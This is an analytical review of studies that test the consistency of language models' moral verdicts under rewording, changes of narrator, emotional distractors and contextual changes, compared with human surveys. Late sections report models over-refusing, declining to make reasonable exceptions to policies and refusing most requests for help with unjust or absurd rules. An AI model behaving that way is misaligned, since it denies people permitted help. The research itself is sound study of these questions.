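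| Persuasion: blame from others | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." | 11.6% |
| Persuasion: narrator's habit | "This isn't the first time I've done this." | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: self-justification | "I don't think I did anything wrong here." | 11.0% |
| Persuasion: support from others | "My friends agree I wasn't wrong." | 9.1% |
| Persuasion: other person's habit | "She's done this kind of thing before." | 10.6% |

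The tea post produced 26 flips, and 24 of them moved the boyfriend from blameless to blamed.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

To see how many flips came from random variation between runs, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model every original post three times. They took the most common answer as the reference verdict. The next table compares the flip rates with the share of original posts on which a model's three answers were not all the same.

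| Model | Three answers not all the same | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits lies largely within the models' ordinary self-disagreement of 4–13%. This comparison makes the models look slightly more stable than they are. Suppose a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its three answers will not all match in 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% of cases, but a fourth answer will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. Randomness alone should therefore produce flip rates well below the self-disagreement rates in the first column, so the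 surface edits probably had a small effect of their own. Even without this correction, GPT-4.1's flip rate for surface edits is nearly twice its self-disagreement rate. The 24.3% flip rate for changes in point of view is far above the noise with or without the correction.

Flips were more common on posts where a model was already unsure. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 posts 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of its answers,

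NE = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log 5,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers giving verdict *k*. It is 0 if every answer is the same, 1 if the answers divide evenly among the five verdicts, and 0.31 if they split 80 to 20 between two. They calculated the entropy from 14 of the answers and counted flips against the remaining one, so that the same answer didn't enter both measures. The correlation between uncertainty and flipping ranged from .23 for GPT-4.1 to .49 for DeepSeek. As entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted chance of a flip roughly doubled, from 15–25% to 35–55%.

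How often models changed their verdict also depended on what the original verdict was. The published flip rates are 54% where a model had blamed nobody, 51% where it had blamed everyone, 30% where it had blamed the narrator and 9% where it had blamed the other person. These rates can't be averages over all eleven versions. Models blamed only the other person in 55.6% of the original posts, so the four rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the reported rate is 12.4%. The order of the rates is more reliable than their size, and that order fits Huang's finding that the form of a question matters most in close cases. Many of the flips were serious, since 58% of them changed whether the narrator bore any blame.

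### What else changed along with the narrator

The first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, although it kept the same narrator and only removed the forum's language, so that "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?" In one example, at least three of the four models changed their verdicts on someone who had said that a spouse's love is conditional. The two questions don't mean quite the same thing, since a person can be at fault for something minor, such as forgetting a friend's birthday, without being an asshole.

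The instructions to the judging models also changed. For the original posts, they named the forum and listed its abbreviations, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the point-of-view versions, they described an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault". Oh and Demberg found that new labels alone can change many verdicts, so the 24.3% measures the combined effect of the narration, the question and the labels. The third-person version changed verdicts only six percentage points more often than the first-person version, and this difference is the best available hint of how much the change of narrator added.

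### What readers infer from who is speaking

Changing only the narrator might still change the morally relevant facts. When the boyfriend writes that he only nudged his girlfriend to reconsider, readers have only his word and may suspect that he did more. A neutral narrator who reports the same nudge seems to confirm his account. The boyfriend's closing question also shows that he has doubts about his behaviour, which could count in his favour. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change how deliberate an act seems and how close the reader feels to the people involved.

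A flip may therefore be a sensible response to a different story. One way to check is to see whether people's verdicts change too, but nobody asked people to judge the rewritten posts. Two reviewers read 100 of them, but only to check the quality of the rewriting. Both found the central conflict intact in all 100, but they disagreed about which posts contained smaller, unintended changes. One reviewer flagged 19 posts and the other 8, and their published rate of agreement implies that only one post was flagged by both.

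Without a human baseline, the flip rates show that the models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people.

The closest human evidence comes from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), which used published ratings of a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. Some participants read that the events had just happened in their own team. Others read that they had heard about the events some time later, and this second group rated the doctor's sense of duty about a third of a point lower on a six-point scale. When five models were given the same two versions, their ratings differed by less than a tenth of a point. But the two groups of people also differed in age and in how they were recruited, so the version they read may not explain the difference.

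The models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* are also fairly old now. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) gave newer models first-person and third-person versions of Reddit posts whose top-ranked comment had blamed the writer. A model scored 1 if it blamed the writer less in the first-person version, 0 if it blamed the writer more, and 0.5 if its judgment stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favour people who told their own story. Llama 4 Scout favoured them slightly, at 0.56. These averages don't measure how often verdicts flipped, because a model that flipped a fifth of its verdicts in each direction would also score 0.50.

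Isley and colleagues asked people for verdicts, but only on first-person posts. When the top Reddit comment and a model both blamed the writer, the 200 participants still judged the writer not in the wrong 27% of the time.

Telling a model to take a side has a clearer effect. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o's average score for a set of dilemmas was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. People's scores would presumably shift too, but the study has no human scores.

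### When self-justification backfires

The persuasive remarks raise a different problem because some of them are evidence. If the girlfriend has done "this kind of thing before", the boyfriend may have more reason to speak up. Changing the verdict can then be reasonable, even if the new information comes from an interested party.

Of the three remarks against the narrator, the one saying that other people blamed the narrator raised blame the most, by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification was meant to help the narrator, but it increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. When the boyfriend's closing question in the tea post was replaced with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude now called him "paternalistic".

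Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Many people would probably do the same. The rewriting may also have removed morally relevant details. Gemini had instructions to replace any sign of self-doubt, and in one published example it deleted the narrator's admission of feeling bad about "blowing up", so the narrator shows less remorse in that version.

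Stating an opinion can also work in the user's favour. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Tennant, Henke and colleagues simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice on a dilemma. When the user first said what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards that view by 2–6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Firm opinions hurt the Reddit narrators, perhaps because they were defending what they had already done, whereas these users were still deciding what to do.

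### Three ways of giving the task

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to the task format on a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. In one format, the model had to give its explanation before its verdict. In another, they moved the instructions to the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message. In the third, the model received only the post, and another model sorted its free-form reply into one of the five verdicts. The verdict was the same in all three formats in only 35.7% of cases.

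That figure appears to depend heavily on the free-form replies. When every format asked for a verdict from a list, each model gave the same verdict in all three formats 59% to 68% of the time. The sorting was also unreliable. In a check of 59 replies, the sorting model agreed with one human reviewer 48% of the time and with the other 56%, while the reviewers agreed with each other 68% of the time.

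The sample also had a higher share of difficult posts than the forum does. It included equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so posts where only the other person was at fault, the most stable kind, made up a quarter of it instead of more than half. Agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

The free-form replies still matter because they resemble what a person gets after typing a conflict into a chatbot. On the unaltered posts in the sample, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts when asked for a verdict first, but in only 9.2% of free-form replies, which mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead. A test with fixed answers can therefore make a chatbot look much more willing to criticize its users than it is in conversation.

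Reasoning before answering barely made verdicts more consistent across the three list formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3, the model it was built on. The gap was larger between OpenAI's o3-mini, at 78.4%, and GPT-4.1, at 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than reasoning. When reasoning models rechecked their conclusions under all three formats, their verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. The rechecking may not have caused the disagreement, since different models tended to recheck the same posts, presumably the hard ones.

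### Emotional stories before the dilemma

The persuasive remarks concern the people in the conflict, but Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested text unrelated to the conflict in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*. They rewrote 30 short stories, which people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, as experiences of the model. In an unpleasant one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs "your" sleeve outside a train station. The prompt then continues with "Later" and a moral question. The researchers also tried 30 pictures, which generally had weaker effects than the stories.

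The table shows the average probability that each model chose the right action in clear-cut cases, such as helping a hit-and-run victim, and the average probability that it called an everyday act wrong.

| Model | Right action: no story | Neutral | Unpleasant | Act is wrong: no story | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
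| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

Shaw and colleagues report shifts of 30 percentage points or more "in some cases", but in the clear-cut cases only Llama's choices shifted by that much. A neutral story alone produced about 21 of Llama's 30 points, so much of the effect came from adding any story rather than from its emotional tone. On the everyday acts, tone mattered a great deal for every model. On a third set, of 250 Reddit posts, verdict probabilities moved by up to 28 points on average, but in no consistent direction across models.

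After an unpleasant story, Gemma called virtually everything wrong, including acts it had previously called good. No people judged these items after reading the stories, but a human baseline is hardly necessary to interpret this result.

GPT-4.1's choices in clear-cut cases moved by 1.4 points, while its verdicts on everyday acts moved by more than 31. Part of this difference may arise because the story was in the user's question for the clear-cut cases but in the system prompt for the everyday acts. Developers often use the system prompt to describe a character for the model to play, so a model given a disgusting encounter there may answer as someone in a bad mood would. Qwen's written reasoning supports this explanation, since it covered how a bad experience with a roommate might affect what the person would do next. Letting Qwen reason did not reduce the effect, and instructing the models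 to ignore irrelevant context did not help consistently.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding an emotional state to a situation without changing the action shifted smaller models' ratings more than larger models' ratings. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), dark stories placed before moral questions worsened several models' answers more when told in the first person than in the third.

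Stronger models may be harder to distract. Tennant and colleagues inserted irrelevant remarks, produced with the prompt "Talk about the weather", into some conversations. None of the four models changed its advice appreciably, even when the remarks were in capital letters. But a remark about the weather is much milder than a drunk pulling at one's sleeve, and it came from the user during the conversation, not from a system prompt.

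## Changes of context that also move people

A steady judge would ignore an irrelevant detail, such as a drunk at a train station in a story about a lie, but some other details do change people's verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, by Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer, tests such changes. In their example, a law-abiding person who would never smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. A model that never changed its verdict in their experiment would be consistent but unlike people.

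### One hostage dilemma in four versions

Sauter and Schirmer began with MoralChoice, a published set of dilemmas built around ten rules such as "Do not kill" and "Do not break the law". They kept the dilemmas in which three annotators agreed that exactly one of the two possible actions broke the rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three new versions of each, and the researchers checked them by hand. Of the 302 dilemmas in the final set, 269 had a version that stressed the consequences of breaking the rule, 138 had one that stressed someone's suffering, and 178 had one that put a friend or relative in a stranger's place.

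In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The options are always "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader".

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" |
| Suffering | The hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" are audible on a recording |
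| Relationship | The hostages are "your family" |

The researchers meant to change only the emphasis, but the consequences version adds further crimes that aren't in the original story. Killing the leader now achieves something extra, so a reader has a fairly good reason to reconsider. The screams add much less, since anyone would expect hostages to be frightened.

The consequences and suffering versions are also 10 to 12 words longer than the originals on average, while the relationship versions are only one or two words longer. The study had no comparison version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so some of the effect of the longer versions could come from adding any sentence, as happened when Shaw and colleagues gave Llama a neutral story.

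### The contextual preference shift

Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats, with the options in both orders and ten repetitions of each. The contextual preference shift is the difference between a model's average answers to two versions:

CPS = *P*(break the rule, changed story) − *P*(break the rule, original story).

This is the shift *m*(*v′*) − *m*(*v*) from the first section, with the probability of breaking the rule as the verdict. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 21 of 60 when they are family. Its probabilities are 0.20 and 0.35, so its shift is +0.15. Suppose 19 of 33 people would kill the leader to save strangers, and 23 of another 33 would to save family. Their shift is 0.70 − 0.58 = +0.12. The model chooses to kill much less often than people do, but changing the hostages from strangers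 to family shifts its answers about as much as theirs.

Refusals can distort this measure. If a model gives no usable answer in one of the formats, its probability for that format counts as 0.5. A model that always kept the rule in the original story but refused to discuss the changed one would therefore appear to have moved halfway towards breaking it. This is a small problem here because most of the 22 models gave unusable answers less than 5% of the time.

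In the original stories, 19 of the models usually kept the rule. The changes moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stricter models moved about as much as the others. On Sauter and Schirmer's fitted line, a model that breaks the rule 30% of the time in the original story does so about 39% of the time when the story stresses consequences, and one that starts at 50% rises to about 60%. A model's firm refusal to break the rule in the original story therefore doesn't show that it will refuse in the next version.

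Some shifts were much larger than the averages. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people became moderately more willing to impose the ban when the story described the harm it would prevent. The same change moved some models from never choosing the ban to always choosing it.

Newer proprietary models followed the rules more than their predecessors did and shifted less. GPT-5.1 shifted by only 0.053 for consequences, 0.037 for suffering and 0.047 for relationships. Newer Llama and DeepSeek models, which anyone can download, became more sensitive. These trends are based on three or four models per company, none newer than November 2025. On average, though, proprietary models reacted more to suffering and relationships than the downloadable models did.

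In the main experiment, the models ran with reasoning switched off. Switching it on changed the average shifts for GPT-5.1 by at most 0.014, but for the small model Qwen3-8B it reduced the shift for consequences from 0.175 to 0.116.

### What moved people

For comparison, 132 volunteers answered 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of a given dilemma, which matches the way the models saw them. The next table compares the volunteers' average shifts with the models' average shifts on the 108 dilemmas that had all three changed versions. The average for all 22 models is calculated from the published company averages.

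| What the story stresses | People | 22 models | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.077 |
| Suffering | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| A close relationship | 0.122 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.058 |

Most models changed their judgments most when the story stressed consequences, while people changed theirs most when it involved someone close to them. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond to reasons stated in the text, while people respond to feelings that the text evokes but doesn't state.

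The survey is strong evidence that all three changes move people, but much weaker evidence about which moves them most. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for suffering and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships. A rough calculation from the published estimates puts the gap between relationships and consequences at about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The models' averages fall inside all three human intervals, though only barely for relationships.

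The instructions may also have influenced the order. They told people to go with their gut feeling, which probably gives more weight to family and screams than to a clause about future crimes. Most of the volunteers were European and under 35, and people elsewhere may feel differently about what they owe their relatives.

People and models also seemed to differ in more specific ways on individual dilemmas. When a military order told the decision-maker to stand down while civilians were in danger, every change of context shifted people's judgments a lot but hardly affected the models'. In dilemmas about assisted death, describing the patient's agony changed people's judgments but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer propose that both results could come from training models to follow instructions and avoid dangerous topics, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

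### Agreement before the change and after it

Sauter and Schirmer measured separately whether a model gives the same verdicts as people on the original stories and whether it reacts as they do when the stories change. For the originals, they classed the verdicts on each dilemma as for breaking the rule, against it, or ambiguous (40% to 60% in favour). They then counted how many of the 20 dilemmas fell into the same class for a model and the volunteers.

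For the shifts, they ranked the 20 dilemmas by how far each change moved people, ranked them again by how far it moved the model, and correlated the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Here are eight of the models:

| Model | Same class, of 20 | Consequences | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | .40 | .50 | .28 |
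| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | .34 | .41 | .32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | .40 | .20 | .09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | −.12 | .15 | .28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | .17 | −.12 | .43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | .06 | .11 | .03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 7 | .52 | .61 | .18 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 | .17 | −.01 | −.24 |

A model that agrees with people on the original stories doesn't necessarily respond as they do when the stories are changed. OpenHermes agreed with people on only seven of the originals, yet its shifts for consequences and suffering followed people's more closely than any other model's in the table did. GPT-4.1 agreed on ten, but its shifts for consequences were, if anything, in the wrong order. Llama's shifts followed people's for relationships but not for suffering.

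Sauter and Schirmer go further and call the two kinds of agreement "largely detached", but their figures for all 22 models don't really support this. The average of each model's three rank correlations correlates at about .6 with its agreement on the originals. So the models that matched people best on the originals also tended to shift more as people did, though OpenHermes was the most striking exception. The .6 is uncertain because there are only 22 models and many of them are related.

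The survey is also too small to rank the dilemmas reliably. About 33 people saw each version, so the measured shift for a single dilemma is typically off by about 11 percentage points by chance, roughly as much as the average shift. For consequences, the published effect size implies that the 20 human shifts varied about as much as they would by chance if the true shifts were all equal. A model that reproduced people's true shifts perfectly could then still score close to zero. For suffering and relationships, roughly half of the variation looks real, so such a model would probably score around .7.

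So a low correlation in the table doesn't show that a model reacts unlike people. The high correlations aren't very reliable either, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation has to exceed about .45 to be significant, and only six of the 66 published ones do. Still, 48 of the 66 are positive, which suggests a weak resemblance between the changes that move models and those that move people. We would learn much more from surveying ten times as many people on the same 20 dilemmas than from testing another 22 models.

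OpenHermes and Mistral 7B Instruct are fine-tuned from the same base model. They agreed with people on the same number of original cases, but their shifts for suffering correlated with people's at .61 and −.01, respectively. Fine-tuning may therefore affect how a model responds to context even when it doesn't change how often the model agrees with people on the original cases, though the size of the survey limits this comparison too.

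Researchers can also adjust a model's response to context directly. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B on original and changed stories and averaged the differences. Adding a multiple of this average while the model read a changed story made the shift in its judgment larger, and subtracting it made the shift smaller. These adjustments lowered scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer did not check whether the adjusted model's shifts were closer to people's.

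Newer models provide more evidence that a verdict on the original question can leave out much of how a model responds to changes of context. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and four other models choose which of two groups to save, then added a remark favouring one of them. In 44% of the cases where a model had shown no clear preference at first, a remark favouring one group had a significantly different effect from an equivalent remark favouring the other. The bias in the model's original choices explained only about a sixth of the variation in this imbalance. But many of the remarks, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, apply social pressure rather than add moral facts, and the study had no human participants.

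### Predicting loyalty without sharing it

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) makes it unlikely that models react weakly to relationships because they can't predict how much people favour those close to them. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime, from a shove in a hallway to a serious burglary, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to answer three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it?

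More than 90% of the time on average, the models judged that reporting the crime was right, and they answered about as often that they would report it themselves. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often the closer the relationship between the witness and the culprit. When a best friend had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting the break-in was right but that people wouldn't do it, out of loyalty.

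The survey volunteers chose between "I kill the leader" and "I refuse", and someone who would kill to save their family may not believe that doing so is right. The models' own decisions seem to follow their judgments of what is right. So part of the gap on relationships could arise because the volunteers said what they would do, while the models' answers reflected what one should do.

The accuracy of the models' predictions about people is less certain. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions ranked these cases much as the annotators did. But the annotators judged whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people do report it. The crimes also leave little room for loyalty to affect whether people think reporting is right, since almost anyone would call it right to report a beating that puts someone in hospital.

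### Pulling a lever and pushing a man

The oldest example of a context that changes people's judgments is the difference between the switch and footbridge cases. Psychologists call a harmful act personal when the agent uses their own force on the victim, as in a push, and impersonal when a mechanism such as a lever comes in between. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a replication across 45 countries again found people reluctant to use personal force, although the strength of this reluctance varied.

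Before they studied how people react to justifications, Garcia and colleagues collected yes-or-no verdicts on 60 classic scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. People approved of the harmful act more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones, and both models did the same. The size of this difference (Cohen's *d*) was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003, the model behind the .95 correlation.

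Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the spread among respondents, so the model's *d* of 12 can be 17 times people's without its approval having fallen 17 times as far. If people's approval falls from 60% to 50%, with a spread of 15 points between individuals, *d* is 0.67. If a model's approval falls from 60% to 40%, the drop is twice as large, but with a spread of only 2 points between runs, *d* is 10. Thirty runs of one model resemble each other far more than thirty people do, so much of the gap in *d* probably reflects the runs' uniformity. Still, the later model was less willing than people to approve of harm in personal dilemmas, so it did exaggerate the human pattern somewhat.

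The human result is uncertain. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported no difference between the two kinds of dilemma on the same test, because the threshold for significance was then a *p*-value below .001. The experiment also compares two groups of different stories rather than two versions of the same story, so the groups may differ in more than personal force. Garcia and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of one generation of models, which is now several years old.

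Somewhat later models mostly kept the distinction between pulling the lever and pushing the man. Seven of the eight chatbots in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) would pull the lever, and six of those refused to push the man. Gemini endorsed both actions, and Mistral declined to choose in either case.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times in several wordings. The table shows how often the models endorsed the sacrifice under two kinds of prompt: one that described the case in full and asked "Should I?", and one that only named the case and asked whether the act was morally permissible.

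| Model | Lever, "Should I?" | Push, "Should I?" | Lever, permissible? | Push, permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 71% | 100% | 53% |
| o3 | 94% | 43% | 97% | 9% |

In the 42-country study by Awad and colleagues, the gap between the switch and the push was 30 points. GPT-4o's gap is about 100 points under both wordings, so it makes the same distinction as people but much more sharply. On the fully described cases, o3-mini and o3, which reason before they answer, have gaps of 29 and 51 points, much closer to the human one. It is too early to credit reasoning for this, because o3's gap grows to 88 points when the question is about permissibility, and o3 refused to answer the described footbridge question 30% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 100% for the lever is weak evidence of its moral judgment, because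 it kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant.

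## Dilemmas built from scratch: exceptions to rules, means and side effects, and added options

The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways at once, and both are so famous that a model may repeat the usual answers from its training data. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a structure and then writing stories to fit it, changing one morally important feature at a time. Three of the four main studies of this kind tested models released before 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The fourth includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

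### When people allow an exception to a rule

Almost everyone agrees that you shouldn't cut in line but makes exceptions. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a collection of 148 cases in which someone might break one of three rules, along with the verdicts of Americans recruited online.

Sixty-six cases are about waiting in line at a deli, an airport, a bathroom or a classroom. Another 54 are about property. In these, a rich stranger asks a man named Hank to do something to the house of Hank's neighbour, such as paint the front door blue or demolish the building. The stranger offers between $100 and $1 million, or threatens to kill Hank's son. The last 28 cases use a rule the researchers invented. Children at a summer camp may not "cannonball" into the pool, which means jumping in with their knees held to their chest. In half of these cases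 the rule exists because splashes ruin the pictures in a nearby art tent, and in the other half because the noise distracts the children there.

| Case | People's approval |
|---|---|
| Skipping the line because your flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Skipping the line because you are diabetic and urgently need sugar | 88% |
| Breaking all the neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save Hank's son | 87% |
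| Making a big splash but no noise, when the rule protects the art | 32% |
| Jumping in to escape a bee, when the rule prevents noise | 70% |

The pool figures are average answers on a four-step scale. Jin and colleagues counted the lowest answer, "definitely not OK", as 25%, so the splash received close to the lowest possible score.

The invented rule is the best test of whether a model understands what a rule is for. In one case, a child wants to do a belly flop, which will be loud but won't splash. This is harmless if the rule is meant to protect the art from splashes, but not if it is meant to prevent noise. The sentence about the child is the same in both versions, so a model has to use the rule's purpose to judge the case.

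### Asking the model one step at a time

The main model was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. When Jin and colleagues asked it directly whether breaking the rule was OK, it matched people's overall verdict in 64.4% of cases. That is barely better than always answering "no", which would be right 60.8% of the time because people allowed only 58 of the 148 exceptions. When InstructGPT disagreed with people, it was nearly always because it forbade something they allowed. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgments, did no better, at 61.3%.

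The researchers then had InstructGPT answer a series of questions before giving its verdict: whether the action breaks a rule, what the rule is for, who will be worse or better off and by how much, and whether the gains outweigh the losses. The questions come from a theory that people judge exceptions to rules by considering what everyone affected could agree to.

Accuracy can look respectable for a model that never allows anything, so Jin and colleagues mainly used another score, F1. For the permitted cases it is

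F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's permissions that people also gave, and *R* is the share of people's permissions that the model also gave. They calculated the same score for the forbidden cases and averaged the two, weighted by the number of cases. Always answering "no" scores 46.0.

| | Direct question | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Weighted F1 | 53.9 | 64.5 |
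| Exceptions correctly allowed, of 58 | about 6 | about 24 |
| Exceptions wrongly allowed, of 90 | about 1 | about 17 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published error rates. With the questions, InstructGPT allowed exceptions much more often, but the added exceptions were almost as likely to be wrong as right. Overall, it got only two or three more cases right.

The improvement also came almost entirely from the rule about waiting in line, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. On the property cases it stayed at about 70, the same score as always answering "no". On the pool cases it rose from 50.5 to 54.0, while random guessing scored 48.4. People often write about waiting in line, and the property cases had been in print since 2018, but the camp's pool rule was new. With only 28 pool cases the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the method carried over to an unfamiliar rule.

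InstructGPT seems to have had particular trouble with the purpose of a rule, doing worse than random guessing on questions about whether an action went against that purpose. In one case, rain had already ruined the art, so a splash could do no further damage. People mostly allowed the jump, but InstructGPT forbade it because it still broke the rule. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case.

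Jin and colleagues also tested whether models respond alike to texts that look alike, an idea much like the explanation Schröder and colleagues later gave. Across all the cases, the similarity of two texts correlated only .19 with the similarity of InstructGPT's verdicts on them. The correlation was .90 for cases about bathroom lines and −.87 for cases in which the stranger offers $100, but those figures come from 12 and eight pairs. The test was also weak, because the verdicts of a model that almost always answers "no" hardly vary.

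### Exceptions and newer models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still cites the 2022 result, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current models. A rerun would be harder to interpret now because the cases and the human answers have been online for four years.

The closest modern comparison is *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), in which 303 people and models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4, decided whether to make exceptions to a policy. The models refused significantly more often than people in the vast majority of comparisons. People made exceptions more often as the departure from the policy became smaller, but the models rarely made any.

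Models can be just as strict when there is little reason to obey a rule. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models from seven families refused 75% of requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The study has no human comparison, and refusing to help someone break a rule is different from judging that the rule should be followed. Still, the strictness seen in InstructGPT has evidently not disappeared, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that most companies' newer models keep to rules more than their older ones. The cause may have changed, however, since InstructGPT often missed the reason for an exception, while the models in *Blind Refusal* sometimes discussed what was wrong with the rule and refused anyway.

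### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

When an action causes both harm and good, the harm is a means if it brings about the good, and a side effect if the action causes the two separately. A simple way to tell them apart is to imagine the case without the victim. Diverting the trolley would still save the five workers if nobody were standing on the side track, but without the large man on the footbridge, nothing would stop the trolley.

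Whether harm is a means or a side effect seems to make only a modest difference to people's verdicts. In the 42-country study by Awad and colleagues, approval was nine percentage points lower in the loop case, where the worker's body has to stop the trolley, than in the switch case. The drop was larger in the footbridge case, which also involves pushing someone.

Nie and colleagues looked for this distinction in models. They collected stories from 24 psychology papers. Twenty were about what causes an event, and only four supplied the 62 moral stories. Norm violation was a factor in the causal stories. In one, two children break a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one of them, and people tend to say that the child who wasn't allowed on it caused the damage. The model text-davinci-003 favoured such abnormal events as causes even more strongly than people did.

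Experts labelled each moral story by five factors, including whether the harm was a means to an end. Nie and colleagues measured each factor's influence by comparing the average rate of "yes" answers with and without it, as in the Moral Machine studies. The table gives the results for four factors.

| Factor | Usual human tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect | More permissible | No clear preference in any model |
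| No personal force | More permissible | Same tendency only in ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Harm would happen anyway | More permissible | Strong tendency in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1 |
| The person acting also benefits | More permissible | Opposite tendency in ChatGPT and GPT-4, same in Claude 1 |

The fifth factor was whether someone redirects the threat or the people in danger, and the models' tendencies there were too uncertain to interpret.

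These stories were not new, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the differences. Misreading doesn't explain them well either, because when Nie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain ten of the moral verdicts on which it had differed from people, it got the facts right every time. They also noticed that the larger models often favored inaction even when acting would save more people, much as the chatbots did in Cheung and colleagues' experiments.

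The missing preference for side effects is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 62 stories were not matched pairs. The stories with harm as a side effect differed from the others in many ways. If the distinction between means and side effects changes judgments by about nine percentage points, as in the switch and loop cases, such a comparison could easily fail to detect it.

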